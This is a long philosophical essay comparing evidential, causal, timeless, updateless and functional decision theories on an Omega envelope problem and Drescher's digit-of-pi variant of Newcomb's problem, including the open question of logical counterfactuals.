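Richard Jeffrey proposed another repair, *ratification*, under which you should make only *ratifiable* decisions. A final decision is ratifiable if you would still prefer to carry it out after taking into account what making it tells you about the world. The test depends on a gap between deciding and doing, since you have to compare carrying out your decision with doing something else at the last moment. The gap can be tiny, as in one of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, where a cosmic ray very occasionally makes an agent do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done.

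Yudkowsky and Soares claim that ratification does not stop an EDT agent from paying the blackmailer, because she pays even if she knows that she is going to pay. The matching claim about the envelope is that she refuses the £10 even if she knows that she is going to refuse it. Whether this is true depends on whether Omega predicts what she decides or what she actually does, in cases where she slips and does something else. If his prediction is always right, the results are as follows.

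| | Omega predicts the decision | Omega predicts the act |
|---|---|---|
| You decide to refuse, and refuse | £1,000,000 | £1,000,000 |
| You decide to refuse, but take | £1,000,010 | £10 |
| You decide to take, and take | £10 | £10 |
| You decide to take, but refuse | £0 | £1,000,000 |

If Omega predicts decisions, a woman who has decided to refuse the £10 knows that her envelope is full, even if she then takes the note. She would rather take the note, so her decision to refuse is not ratifiable. Deciding to take it is ratifiable, because the envelope is then empty and £10 is better than nothing. Requiring decisions to be ratifiable therefore changes EDT's answer from refusing the note to taking it.

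If Omega predicts acts, a woman who has decided to refuse would lose by taking the note at the last moment, since that would mean Omega had foreseen it and the envelope was empty. Her decision to refuse is therefore ratifiable. If she had decided to take the note, she would do far better if she ended up refusing, so that decision isn't ratifiable. EDT therefore still recommends refusing when decisions must be ratifiable.

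In a middle case, Omega foresees a fraction *f* of slips and otherwise predicts the decision. For someone who has decided to refuse, refusing is worth £1,000,000 and taking the note is worth (1 − *f*) × £1,000,000 + £10, so refusing is ratifiable if *f* is at least 1 in 100,000. For someone who has decided to take the note, taking it is worth £10 and refusing is worth *f* × £1,000,000, so taking is ratifiable only if *f* is at most 1 in 100,000. If Omega foresees even one slip in a thousand, refusing is the only ratifiable choice.

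Armstrong wrote that Omega had predicted your "actions", and an infallible predictor of actions foresees every slip. So Yudkowsky and Soares's claim applies to his version of the story. But they also say that ratification can make EDT two-box in Newcomb's problem, which is true only if that predictor misses nearly all the slips. If she foresaw them as the blackmailer does, one-boxing would be ratifiable. The verdicts differ because of different assumptions about the predictors, not because of how the money got into the box or envelope. The tickle defence also depends on the predictor missing slips. If Omega could detect only your inclination and you had already felt it, a last-minute departure from it would give you no evidence about what is in the envelope.

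Isaacs and Levinstein distrust ratification because it sometimes forbids every available act. That problem doesn't arise here, since at least one of the two decisions is ratifiable whatever the value of *f*.

### Holding the contents fixed

*Egan and Agents* offers a repair that does change EDT's answer. It responds to a dilemma from Andy Egan, in which Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them and thinks he probably isn't one, but he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button. CDT recommends pressing because it uses his present low probability of being a psychopath. Most people think he shouldn't press, and EDT gives the same answer. But EDT also seems to imply that Coco should give up chocolate, so the paper looks for a version of EDT that gets both cases right.

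Its test is to find a feature of the world that matters to you and is correlated with your options but not caused by your choice. You suppose first that the feature is present, then that it is absent, and ask each time whether EDT evaluates one of the options incorrectly. If it does both times, you know in advance that EDT will mislead you. For that decision only, you replace your conditional probabilities with "fictive" ones that are the same for every option, normally the average of the originals.

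In the paper's figures, a migraine has a value of −100 for Coco and chocolate has a value of 1. The probability that he is in the pre-migrainous state is 0.9 if he eats and 0.2 if he abstains, so under EDT eating scores −89 and abstaining scores −20. If we use the average probability, 0.55, for both, eating scores −54 and abstaining scores −55, so he can eat the chocolate. Paul still shouldn't press the button, because pressing it might cause his death, and the test does not remove causal effects.

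A full envelope is a feature of the right sort. If your envelope is full, taking the note would leave you with £1,000,010, but EDT values taking it at £10. If your envelope is empty, refusing would leave you with nothing, but EDT values refusing at £1,000,000. EDT therefore fails in both cases. The probability of a full envelope is 1 given that you refuse and 0 given that you take the note. Using the average, ½, for both options makes refusing worth £500,000 and taking the note worth £500,010. Any other shared probability would also make taking the note worth £10 more than refusing.

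An evidentialist can object that, if Omega is infallible, there is never a case in which someone hears the announcement, has a full envelope and takes the £10, so EDT has not misjudged anything. Answering her requires the causal theorist's premise that the envelope would have held the same amount whichever option you chose. *Egan and Agents* admits that it brings in an aspect of CDT, but claims to justify this on purely epistemic grounds. The paper also accepts that its repair makes EDT two-box in Newcomb's problem, so the repair doesn't help someone who wants to one-box there and take the £10 here.

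## The case for taking: the envelope is already settled

A causal theorist who meets Omega thinks first about Alpha's coin. It landed before Omega appeared, and nothing she does now can put money into the envelope or take any out. Either the envelope holds £1,000,000 whatever she does about the note, or it holds nothing whatever she does. Let *p* be her probability that it is full. Then

EU(take) = p × £1,000,010 + (1 − p) × £10 = p × £1,000,000 + £10

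EU(refuse) = p × £1,000,000 + (1 − p) × £0 = p × £1,000,000

Taking the note is worth £10 more than refusing it for every value of *p*, and Omega's accuracy doesn't appear in the sum. The announcement may still influence her *p*, but unlike an EDT agent, she uses the same *p* for both options.

Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* explains the difference by distinguishing two ways of supposing something. We know that Hitler never used a nuclear weapon. If we suppose *indicatively* that Germany had one in 1944, we keep that knowledge and infer that something, perhaps sabotage, prevented its use. If we suppose it *subjunctively*, we ask what would have happened, and Hitler would probably have used it. EDT uses indicative supposition. An agent who adds "I refuse" to everything she knows, including the announcement, concludes that her envelope is full. CDT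 uses subjunctive supposition. If she were to refuse, she would get whatever is in the envelope, so she can be unsure how much she would get only if she is unsure what is already there.

### Dominance and the friend who knows

The same argument works without *p*. In the table of four combinations, taking the note is £10 better whether the envelope is full or empty, so taking dominates refusing.

Dominance can mislead, though. The same chapter describes a student who reasons that she will have more fun if she doesn't study for an exam, whether she is going to pass or fail. She overlooks the fact that studying affects whether she passes. Both theories therefore require the columns of a decision table to be independent of the acts, but CDT requires causal independence and EDT requires probabilistic independence. The envelope's contents are causally independent of the choice, but they are no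 longer probabilistically independent of the choice once Omega has made his announcement. An evidentialist can therefore accept dominance as a principle and deny that it applies to this table.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that dominance cannot settle disputes between decision theories, because every method of imagining the alternatives has its own version of dominance. They seem to be right. The dominance argument for taking the £10 is the causal calculation in another form, so it adds no independent support.

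Another argument may persuade people who have no theory yet. Suppose Alpha knows what is in the envelope, wants you to be as rich as possible and can secretly signal "take" or "refuse". He signals "take" whether the envelope is full or empty, because taking leaves you £10 richer either way. You know his advice without seeing the signal, so it seems you should follow it. Nozick made this point about Newcomb's problem. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* discusses a related argument in which the adviser is a better-informed version of you. You know that this version of you would take the money, and it seems sensible to defer to it.

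If Omega is infallible, Alpha's advice is odd because only people with empty envelopes ever follow it. Anyone who has heard the announcement and has a full envelope will refuse the £10, whatever Alpha tells her. The causal theorist replies that the advice was good for people with full envelopes too, and that ignoring it left them £10 worse off.

### What happens as she makes up her mind

After the announcement, *p* should equal her probability of refusing, so it changes as she works through the causal argument and learns what she will do.

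| Her probability of refusing, and so of a full envelope | Taking is worth | Refusing is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | £800,010 | £800,000 |
| 50% | £500,010 | £500,000 |
| 10% | £100,010 | £100,000 |
| 0% | £10 | £0 |

Suppose she starts out 80% sure that she will refuse. She calculates that taking is £10 better and leans towards taking. This makes her less confident that the envelope contains money, so the expected values of taking and refusing both fall, but taking is still £10 better. When she is sure that she will take the note, she is also sure that the envelope is empty, and she still prefers £10 to nothing. Nesov's advice under *Omega's subcontracting to Alpha* was to take the £10 and not bother opening the envelope.

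A decision to refuse is not stable in this way. If she were sure she would refuse, she would be sure of the million, and by her own reckoning taking the note would then add £10. So taking is the only choice a causal theorist can settle on. Unlike the ratification test for EDT, this result doesn't depend on whether Omega foresees last-minute slips, because she holds the contents of the envelope fixed either way.

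CDT's recommendation is not always this stable. In a problem called Death in Damascus, Death tells a woman in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. He has already written down where he will look, based on a perfect prediction of where she will be. She can stay, or pay to flee to Aleppo. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, fleeing costs $1,000 and she values survival at $1,000,000. If she expects to stay, she expects Death in Damascus, so CDT recommends Aleppo. Once she expects to flee, she expects him in Aleppo, so CDT recommends Damascus. The two options are equally good only when her probability of staying is 50.05%. The better option keeps changing with her beliefs because it depends on where Death will look. A full envelope is worth the same £1,000,000 to someone who takes the note as to someone who refuses it, so a change in *p* cannot reverse the order of those options.

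### Opening the empty envelope

The taker opens her envelope and finds nothing. She may wish that Alpha's coin had landed the other way, but a causal theorist sees no reason for her to regret her choice, if regretting a choice means thinking that another would have turned out better. If she had refused, the envelope would still have been empty and she would not have had the £10. Lewis defended two-boxers in the same way in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, writing that when they chose, "there were no millions to be had".

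*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* compares them to people choosing between two buttons, labelled "dark" and "blonde". Pressing the button that matches your hair pays a million if you are blonde and a thousand if you are dark-haired. Almost everyone who presses "blonde" leaves with a million, but a dark-haired person who presses "dark" does not miss out on a million by doing so.

On the causal view, the refuser could have taken the £10 and still had her million. Of the two, only she has something to regret, though the loss is small.

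### "If I had refused, I would have got nothing"

The causal argument relies on this sentence, which faces a serious objection. Suppose the envelope is empty and Omega has truthfully made the announcement. He must then have predicted that she would take the note. If she had refused it, with the envelope, announcement and prediction unchanged, he would have been wrong. But in this problem he is never wrong, so the causal theorist is comparing her choice with a case that cannot occur.

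Yudkowsky and Soares make this criticism of CDT in XOR Blackmail and in Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. They think CDT agents go wrong by imagining their own act changing while an accurate prediction of it stays the same. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator adding 6288 and 1048 shows 3159, although the sum is still 7336.

An agent who has almost decided to take the note believes, as a result, that her envelope is empty. If she now supposes that she refuses, she must give up at least one of three assumptions: that the envelope is empty, that Omega has visited her and made his honest announcement, or that he is right about her.

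| Theory | What she keeps | What she gives up | What she gets if she refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | The empty envelope and the visit | Omega's being right | £0 |
| FDT | The empty envelope and Omega's being right | The visit | £0 |
| EDT | The visit and Omega's being right | The empty envelope | £1,000,000 |

The FDT row follows Yudkowsky and Soares's account of the blackmail, in which an agent who asks what would have happened if she had paid concludes that the letter would not have come. Their method of imagining a refusal gives £0 in the envelope case, the same as the CDT method they criticise. So they object to how CDT reaches its answer but accept the answer.

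The causal theorist can also defend the method. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, start from the idea that someone facing an important decision should ask what would happen if she performed each act. Statements of the form "if I were to do this, that would happen" are called counterfactuals. Kment describes the standard way of evaluating them, which comes from Lewis. You imagine a world that matches the actual one until the choice, or shortly before it, and then departs just enough for the other act to occur. In a deterministic world, this takes a small violation of the laws of nature, which philosophers call a "miracle". Omega made his prediction earlier, so it stays the same in the imagined world and turns out to be wrong.

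This doesn't contradict his infallibility if "infallible" means only that he is in fact always right. A woman who has never missed her train can truthfully say that she would have missed it today if she had left ten minutes later. *Two-boxing is irrational* points out that, on Gibbard and Harper's view, even if the predictor is infallible, it is false that he would have foreseen a different act had you performed it. The same reading also makes sense of including cells in a decision table that nobody can end up in. According to *Decisions in Dynamic Settings* (1986), the entries for the options you reject, under the prediction actually made, show what you would have received had you chosen them.

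In ordinary English, we don't always hold the past fixed when we say what would have happened. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives the example of a man who is obsessive about getting eight hours' sleep and got up at eight. It sounds true that if he had got up at six, he would have gone to bed at ten rather than midnight. The paper accepts that Gibbard and Harper can stipulate a reading that holds the past fixed. But stipulating what a sentence means does not show that a rational agent should choose by it, which is what the critics dispute.

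It would also be strange for the dispute to depend on whether Omega is perfectly accurate. Suppose Omega is right 999,999 times in a million. Then one in a million of the refusers who hear the announcement finds an empty envelope, so the case the causal theorist imagines can occur. Making Omega perfect raises EDT's value for refusing by only £1, from £999,999 to £1,000,000. It is hard to see how that could undermine a good argument for taking the note or fix a bad argument for refusing it. Arif Ahmed argues in *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* that it is irrational to think infallibility makes a difference in Newcomb's problem, and attributes the thought to a well-documented cognitive illusion.

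### Bets on the past

Ahmed also gives a case without a predictor that is harder for the causal theorist. In a version Kment discusses, you are certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything you do. You can raise your arm or keep it down, and each act is a bet on whether yesterday's state of the universe, together with the laws, guaranteed that you would keep it down.

| | The past guaranteed that you keep it down | It did not |
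|---|---|---|
| You raise your arm | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| You keep it down | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

Raising your arm is $9 better in each column, and you cannot affect the past, so CDT recommends raising it. But if you raise it, you lose $1, because the past did not guarantee that you would keep it down, whereas you win $1 if you keep it down. Ahmed and Kment both think you should keep it down, and it is hard to disagree with them.

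Kment's remedy is to judge each act only on the assumption that it is compatible with all the facts your decision does not affect, including the laws of nature. If you are certain that those facts determine what you do, you should follow EDT, and if you are certain that they don't, you should follow CDT. If you are unsure, you use a weighted average of the two values. An agent who is certain that her choice is predetermined should therefore refuse the £10. The contents already match Omega's prediction, and she believes that whatever guarantees that the prediction is right is also already a fact.

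That is a serious drawback to repairing the causal theory, because the two cases differ importantly in whom they include. In the bet, everyone who keeps an arm down wins $1 and everyone who raises one loses $1. The refusers Omega visits all have a million only because he doesn't visit refusers with empty envelopes. So someone can keep her arm down and still take the £10, but she needs a better reason for taking it than that the past is fixed, because the past was fixed in the bet too.

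### The same argument in Newcomb's problem

The causal argument also has a consequence that one-boxers reject. In the version of Newcomb's problem with a £10 note in the open box, it recommends taking the note for the same reason, since the calculation ignores how the money got there. Policy reasoning recommends taking the note in the envelope problem but leaving it in this one, where the prediction determines whether there is a million.

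CDT and policy reasoning therefore agree about the envelope for different reasons, as Yudkowsky and Soares say of CDT and FDT in XOR Blackmail. A CDT agent who took the £10 and found the closed box empty would say that if she had left the £10, she would have got nothing, whereas an FDT agent would say that the predictor would have foreseen her leaving the £10 and filled the box.

One of Armstrong's readers told a refuser: "Your choice doesn't change what's inside the envelope. Not even a-causally." A causal theorist needs only the first sentence to justify taking the £10. A one-boxer who takes it also needs the second, and has to explain how a choice can matter to what is in Newcomb's box without causing it, but doesn't matter to what is in Alpha's envelope.

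## The case for taking it as a policy, and what counts as depending on a choice

In his comments under *Omega's subcontracting to Alpha*, Vladimir Nesov showed how a one-boxer can take the £10 without contradicting herself. He treated everyone in the story as a computer program. Alpha's program outputs 1 if the envelope is full and 0 if it is empty. Omega's program determines whether Omega comes, and the player's program determines how she responds if he does. Omega's program reads the player's program because Omega has to predict her, but Alpha's program doesn't read it.

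Let *t* be the player's response to a visit, 1 for taking the note and 0 for refusing it. Let *A* be the output of Alpha's program, and let *O*(*t*) be 1 if Omega visits a player whose response is *t* and 0 if he stays away. Her winnings in pounds are

V(t) = 1,000,000 × A + 10 × t × O(t)

The first term is whatever the envelope holds. The second is the £10, which she gets only if she would take it and Omega comes to offer it. Now she tries both responses:

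V(1) = 1,000,000 × A + 10 × O(1)

V(0) = 1,000,000 × A

*A* is the same in both lines and *O*(1) cannot be negative, so taking is never worse than refusing, and it is £10 better whenever Omega would visit a taker. She doesn't need to know how often he would come. If he visits at every opportunity, he comes to a taker half the time, so takers average £500,005 and refusers £500,000.

She uses the announcement only after she has chosen. According to the announcement, either the envelope is full or she takes the note, but not both. Since she is taking the note, the envelope is empty.

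This calculation is odd because the player, when she considers refusing, allows that Omega might not have come, even though she can see him. Nesov admitted that this is confusing, but one-boxers already accept something similar about Newcomb's closed box, whose contents are also settled before they choose. Nesov described the player as controlling Omega's visits "acausally". Her choice doesn't cause the visit, but the visit depends on a prediction of what her program will do, so a different program would have had different visits.

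We can write the version of Newcomb's problem with a £10 note in the same way. Let *B*(*t*) be 1 if the predictor fills the closed box for a player whose response is *t*. Then

V(t) = 1,000,000 × B(t) + 10 × t

An infallible predictor fills the box only for players who leave the note, so V(0) is £1,000,000 and V(1) is £10. The million-pound term depends on the player's response here, whereas in the envelope problem only the ten-pound term does. A one-boxer needs this difference if she is to leave the note here but take it in the envelope problem.

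One of Armstrong's readers objected that even an agent who tossed a coin to decide about the £10 would do better than Nesov's taker. This is true if we count only the cases in which Omega visits. Suppose Omega foresees each toss. On half of his visits to this agent, she refuses the note and the envelope is full. On the other half, she takes the note and the envelope is empty. She therefore averages £500,005 per visit, while the taker averages £10. But she collects the £10 in a quarter of all cases, while the taker collects it in half of them. Over all cases she averages £500,002.50, which is £2.50 less than the taker.

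Another commenter described a different arrangement, in which Omega will either visit a refuser and give them £1,000,000, or visit a taker and give them £10 and an empty envelope. Someone replied that they would obviously refuse in that case, because the choice controls the payoff.

Nesov's whole calculation depends on the assumption that *A* does not depend on *t*. Few people doubt this when *A* is the result of a coin toss. But Armstrong's problem is a simplified version of one by Drescher, which uses a mathematical fact instead of a coin. Drescher designed his problem to show that a theory built to recommend one-boxing would treat *A* as depending on *t*.

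### Drescher's box and the digit of pi

Drescher's problem, posted in February 2010 in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, is a variant of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The small box always holds $1,000, and you can see whether the large one holds $1,000,000 or nothing. In the ordinary transparent version, from Drescher's book *Good and Real*, the predictor simulates what you would do if you saw the million. If the simulation shows you taking only the large box, he puts the million in it. Otherwise he leaves it empty.

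In the new version, the predictor also picks a very distant digit of pi at random and computes whether it is zero. He tells you the digit's position, but you can't compute the digit yourself, so you assign a probability of 0.1 to its being zero. He fills the large box if either you would one-box on seeing the million or the digit is zero, but not both.

| What you would do on seeing the million | The digit | Large box |
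|---|---|---|
| One-box | Zero | Empty |
| One-box | Not zero | $1,000,000 |
| Two-box | Zero | $1,000,000 |
| Two-box | Not zero | Empty |

You look, and the million is there. You can now infer that if you one-box, the digit of pi is not zero, and if you two-box, it is. Suppose you very much want it to be zero. Two-boxing to make it zero would be absurd, because nobody has a choice about the digits of pi. Yet Drescher argued that timeless decision theory recommends doing so.

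### TDT's test of dependence

Eliezer Yudkowsky set out TDT in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), which extends causal graphs to represent computations whose results we don't yet know, and treats the agent as one of those computations. In the discussion with Drescher, he used an example to explain why a graph needs them. Two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, are about to do the same sum. You could examine every part of both and still not know what they will display, but you would expect them to agree, though neither affects the other. The natural way to draw this is to give the sum itself a place in the graph, with an arrow to each calculator.

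In Newcomb's problem, the agent's own decision procedure takes the place of the sum, with one arrow to her act and another to the prediction. According to *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, she should choose as though she controlled the output of that abstract procedure. When she imagines a different output, she also imagines the change carrying through to every other computation that depends on it, including the predictor's simulation of her, and so she one-boxes.

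Drescher asked what "depends" means here. Yudkowsky answered that a computation *D* depends on a computation *C* if supposing that *C* has a particular output lets you infer something new about *D*'s output. In the neatest case, you can infer *D*'s exact output from each possible output of *C*.

Drescher's problem is an example of that neatest case. Once you have seen the million, you can infer that the digit is not zero if you suppose that you one-box, and that it is zero if you suppose that you two-box. The digit therefore depends on your choice by Yudkowsky's definition. Under TDT, when you imagine changing your choice, you also imagine the digit changing, so you two-box if you want a zero badly enough.

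One commenter thought the problem was only one of wording, and saw no harm in saying that the acidity of water "depends on" a litmus test, as Yudkowsky's definition implies, because the test lets us infer the acidity. Drescher replied that "depends on" was a technical term in a procedure, and that following the procedure leads the agent to take the wrong number of boxes.

To show why two-boxing is wrong, he suggested imagining many people who face the problem with different digits. If 1,000 of them would one-box on seeing the million and 1,000 would two-box, about 100 people in each group have a zero digit. But about 900 of the one-boxers find a million in the large box, compared with only about 100 of the two-boxers. So being a two-boxer doesn't improve your chance of a zero, and it costs most two-boxers a million.

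One commenter gave an answer for the two-boxers. All 100 two-boxers who see the million also have a zero digit. In the ordinary transparent problem, no two-boxer sees the million, so you can't hope to become one who does. Here some do, and they win more than anyone else. The commenter argued that since you have already seen the million, you may as well choose to be one of them. Drescher replied that if you were a two-boxer, the box would probably have been empty, even though you can see that it isn't.

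This is the same argument as the one about the envelope, with the sight of the million in place of Omega's visit and the digit in place of the envelope's contents. In both cases the correlation is a selection effect. The commenter wants to hold the sight of the million fixed, as an EDT agent does, and Drescher doesn't.

### Dai's program

Wei Dai showed in the same discussion how an agent who follows updateless decision theory (UDT) would handle the box. He wrote the situation as a short program that calls the agent's decision procedure twice, once when the predictor simulates her and once when she chooses. To make her strongly want a zero, he had the program add $1,000,000,000 to her payoff whenever the digit is zero, whichever boxes she takes.

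If she finds the large box empty, she should take both boxes, since the small one contains $1,000. So she only has to decide what to do if she sees the million.

| Response to seeing the million | Digit zero (probability 0.1) | Digit not zero (probability 0.9) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,001,000 | $1,000,000 | $100,900,100 |
| Two-box | $1,001,001,000 | $1,000 | $100,101,000 |

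The one-boxer with a zero digit finds the large box empty and leaves with $1,000 and her zero, and the two-boxer with a zero digit gets everything. But one-boxing is still worth $799,100 more on average. The digit adds 0.1 × $1,000,000,000 = $100,000,000 to both rows, so it doesn't affect the comparison, however much she cares about it.

The agent does this calculation even while she is looking at the million, because UDT evaluates responses without using what she has observed. Even Yudkowsky's test of dependence would give the right result if she applied it without using that observation, since supposing that she two-boxes would still tell her what the predictor's simulation shows, but nothing about the digit of pi. TDT goes wrong by applying the test after taking into account what she saw in the box.

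### Yudkowsky's two repairs

Yudkowsky accepted that Drescher had found an unfinished part of his theory, and suggested two ways to finish it. One was to work out which mathematical facts *make* other mathematical facts true. An agent could then imagine her decision procedure giving a different output and trace the consequences, without counting everything she could infer from that output as a consequence of it.

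The other repair, which he preferred, was to distinguish what we learn by mathematical reasoning from what we learn by looking. You know that exactly one of the two conditions is true because you saw a million in a box, not because you proved it. The box should therefore go in the causal graph as a physical object, with arrows leading to it from the prediction and the digit. If you then imagine a different choice, the prediction and the box change, but the digit stays the same because no arrow leads back to it from the box.

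It wasn't clear to Drescher that mathematical facts cause one another at all, or what would stop a graph of them from containing loops. Logical inference, unlike causation, has no built-in direction. If you know that at least one of two statements is true, you can infer either one from the falsity of the other. And if somebody did find a way to tell what would follow from a different answer to a mathematical question, he saw no need for the rest of TDT, because you could just ask whether a one-boxing output would lead to a million dollars.

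He argued against the second repair on the grounds that there is no firm line between proving something and observing it. If a computer proves a theorem and you read the result on the screen, it is unclear whether you learned it by mathematics or by looking. Or suppose the predictor simulates the universe from its laws and starting conditions, and so proves mathematically that there will be a million in your box. If the predictor tells you this, you know the box is full without looking inside.

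Yudkowsky tried to state the second repair more carefully. He suggested that whenever somebody has already run your decision procedure, you should treat that run as a finished physical event with ordinary causal consequences. A correlation between your decision and something else gives you control over that thing only if the correlation doesn't come from anyone having already computed your decision. Without some such limit, he said, your choice would be correlated with the price of fish "via the magic of xor". This version seems to survive the closed-eyes example, because a predictor who simulates the universe has to simulate your choice as well.

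He admitted that the rule looked ad hoc, but he found that it helped with a second problem. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose Omega truthfully tells you that you and Agent X will make the same choice. Omega may have learned this by simulating each of you separately and comparing the results, in which case X could be a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it. Your cooperating would not change what is on the paper. If instead you had studied X's code and your own, and seen that they must give the same output without knowing which, you would have reason to think that your choice also settled X's.

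A commenter objected that it doesn't matter why the choices match. Once you know they do, only two outcomes are left, and mutual cooperation is the better one. People who refuse the £10 reason in the same way. Another commenter's comparison suggests what is wrong with this reasoning. If Omega told you that your answer would be the same as some distant digit of pi, that would not let you choose the digit.

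Someone else proposed a simpler ban on inferring one mathematical fact from another by way of a physical fact. The ban was too strict. A commenter described a game with three boxes, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and a hidden calculation whose result *E* is also 0, 1 or 2. You pick a box, add its number to *E* and divide by 3. You win 1 point if the remainder is 0, 10 if it is 1 and 100 if it is 2. A perfect predictor has forecast your pick, and a display shows the remainder when *E* minus the predictor's forecast is divided by 3.

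Suppose the display shows 0, so *E* equals his forecast. If you expect to pick box 1, then *E* is 1, and box 1 wins you 100 points. If you expect to pick box 0, then *E* is 0, and you would do better with box 2, so you have a reason to switch. Expecting to pick box 2 also gives you a reason to switch. Box 1 is therefore the only stable choice. Each of the other two displays also has one stable choice, which wins 100 points. An agent who isn't allowed to infer anything about *E* from the display has to guess, and averages 37 points.

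The game calls for a narrower ban. You may use the display to work out what *E* is, given what you expect to do, but you must then keep *E* fixed while you consider doing something else. The causal theorist treats the envelope the same way when she concludes that it is empty and still asks what refusing would have got her.

Drescher's more basic complaint was that Yudkowsky's rule is circular. To apply it, you draw arrows from your decision to the physical facts that depend on it, so you must already know which facts those are. But you draw the arrows to find that out. Yudkowsky hoped that his rule was a special case of something more elegant, and said that this was only a hope.

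### Does the program assume the answer?

UDT avoids the error about pi, but Drescher thought it faced a similar difficulty one step earlier, when somebody writes the program. Dai's version uses the same decision procedure for the agent and for the predictor's simulation of her, so when the agent considers a different output, the output changes in both places. Drescher wrote a second program in which the predictor simulates a separate, fixed procedure that happens to give the same output as the agent's. In that program, a different choice by the agent doesn't change the prediction, so if she sees the million, two-boxing gets her $1,000 more.

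Both programs describe the same physical events and give the same payoff for whatever the agent actually does. They differ only in what would have happened if she had done something else. Drescher agreed that Dai's program was the right one, but thought UDT needed to explain why. A decision theory is supposed to determine what depends on a choice, but here whoever wrote the program settled that before the theory was applied.

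Dai answered that a real agent of this kind would consider every possible program for the world, instead of relying on someone to write the program for it. It would use its memories and observations to work out which of them call its own code with those inputs. In a puzzle, we suppose that Omega has already given the agent good evidence about how her situation works.

Another commenter held that the program is part of the problem statement, just like the English description, and that if two faithful translations into code give different results, the description has left something out. Drescher replied that the description includes all the physical facts and leaves out only what would happen if the agent chose differently, which the theory must supply.

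The same commenter later suggested that Drescher's second program describes a different situation, in which Omega simulates somebody else. This suggestion has some merit, since the fixed procedure in that program matches the agent's only by stipulation. But it doesn't settle how alike two procedures must be to count as the same one. Drescher had pointed out that they might run on different hardware, use different methods and disagree about some inputs that never arise. A two-boxer can also accept that the predictor ran a perfect copy of her and still deny that she should imagine its output changing with hers.

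Drescher noted a related choice about which facts the agent should treat as observations to set aside and which as part of the program's background. One of Armstrong's readers illustrated this by accident, writing a program for the envelope problem and concluding from it that refusing the £10 was obviously right. Someone pointed out that the program left out the fact that Omega comes only under certain conditions. Refusers always get a million if Omega's visit is part of the background, but only half the time if the visit might not have happened.

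At least in the envelope problem, we can tell from the story which program to write. A program in which the player's response determines what is in the envelope would match what happens at every visit, but it would contradict Armstrong's note about who sends the envelope.

### Functional decision theory and the missing general rule

Functional decision theory (FDT) keeps TDT's central idea. As Yudkowsky and Soares formulate it, the graph has a node for the mathematical function that the agent's decision procedure computes. Arrows run from that node to her act and to anything else that computes the same function, such as a predictor's model of her. To evaluate an act, the agent supposes that the function outputs it, changes everything downstream of that node to match, and holds the rest fixed.

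In the envelope problem, arrows run from the function to Omega's prediction and from the prediction to his visit. Another arrow runs from the envelope to the visit, but none runs from the function to the envelope. An FDT agent who imagines refusing therefore changes the prediction and perhaps the visit, but not the envelope's contents. She treats the blackmailer's letter in XOR Blackmail the same way. Drescher's digit also stays fixed, because no arrow runs to it from the function.

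This gives the right answers once we have the graph, but it doesn't include a general method for drawing one. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged in 2017 that they had no full account of how to reason about what would happen if a mathematical function had a different output from its actual one. Soares and Fallenstein had treated this as an open problem in 2015.

*counterfactuals thick and thin* uses an example much like Drescher's to explain why the problem is hard. You guess that a coin will land heads, and it lands tails. If you had guessed tails, the coin would still have landed tails. But suppose you define a quantity that is true when exactly one of your guess and the coin is heads. That quantity is true, and if you hold it fixed and change your guess to tails, you conclude that the coin would have landed heads.

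With a real coin, we know which quantity to hold fixed because we know how guesses and coins work. We have no comparable knowledge for mathematical facts we haven't worked out. The best available tool is logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It gives joint probabilities, such as the probability that you two-box and the digit is zero. You can't work out what to hold fixed from those probabilities, just as you can't work out what depends on what in Newcomb's problem from a table of frequencies alone.

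Later work has made the disagreement easier to describe but has not removed this gap. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* sorts the theories by how each uses a causal graph, but the modeller still has to supply the graph. As of 2026, there seems to be no accepted general rule for working out which mathematical facts depend on a choice.

An agent who judges every policy before she has observed anything, using ordinary conditional probabilities, can do without an account of what depends on her choice in the cases of the envelope and Drescher's box, but not in general. Coco's fondness for chocolate was a sign of a coming migraine before he had made any particular observation, so a policy of abstaining would still look like good news to him. Setting observations aside removes the correlations that come from having observed something, but other correlations that give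 an agent no control remain.

### When Alpha uses a digit of pi

Suppose Alpha uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin, as Armstrong allows, and fills the envelope if the digit is odd. After the announcement, you can infer that if you refuse the £10, the digit is odd, and if you take it, the digit is even.

Yudkowsky's original test therefore makes the digit depend on your choice, and a TDT agent who relied on the test would refuse the £10. If Alpha had tossed a coin instead, she would apparently have taken the money. The test applies to mathematical computations, and the toss is a physical event that her decision doesn't influence, so she would hold its result fixed when she imagined choosing differently. It is hard to believe that she should give up £10 because Alpha used a digit rather than a coin, when the odds and payoffs are the same and she knows as little about one as the other.

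In a comment under *Omega's subcontracting to Alpha*, Yudkowsky said he would take the money. He wrote that if he were the sort of person who rejected it, Omega would have told him something else to begin with, "but the digit of pi would have been the same". He added that he couldn't quite say how to compute this formally.

Nesov's calculation doesn't change, because *A* can stand for the output of a program that computes a digit just as it can stand for a coin toss, and neither program reads the player's program. A policy reasoner can judge her policy from before a coin toss, but the digit has always had its value. For the digit, "before" has to mean before she has worked it out, and different people might know more or less about it.

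This makes no difference to her choice about the envelope. Let *q* be her probability, before any visit, that the digit makes the envelope full. If Omega visits whenever he truthfully can, a taker gets a visit with probability 1 − *q*, so taking beats refusing by an average of £10 × (1 − *q*). This advantage is £5 when *q* is one half, and would be zero if she could work out the digit and knew that the envelope was full. It is never negative.

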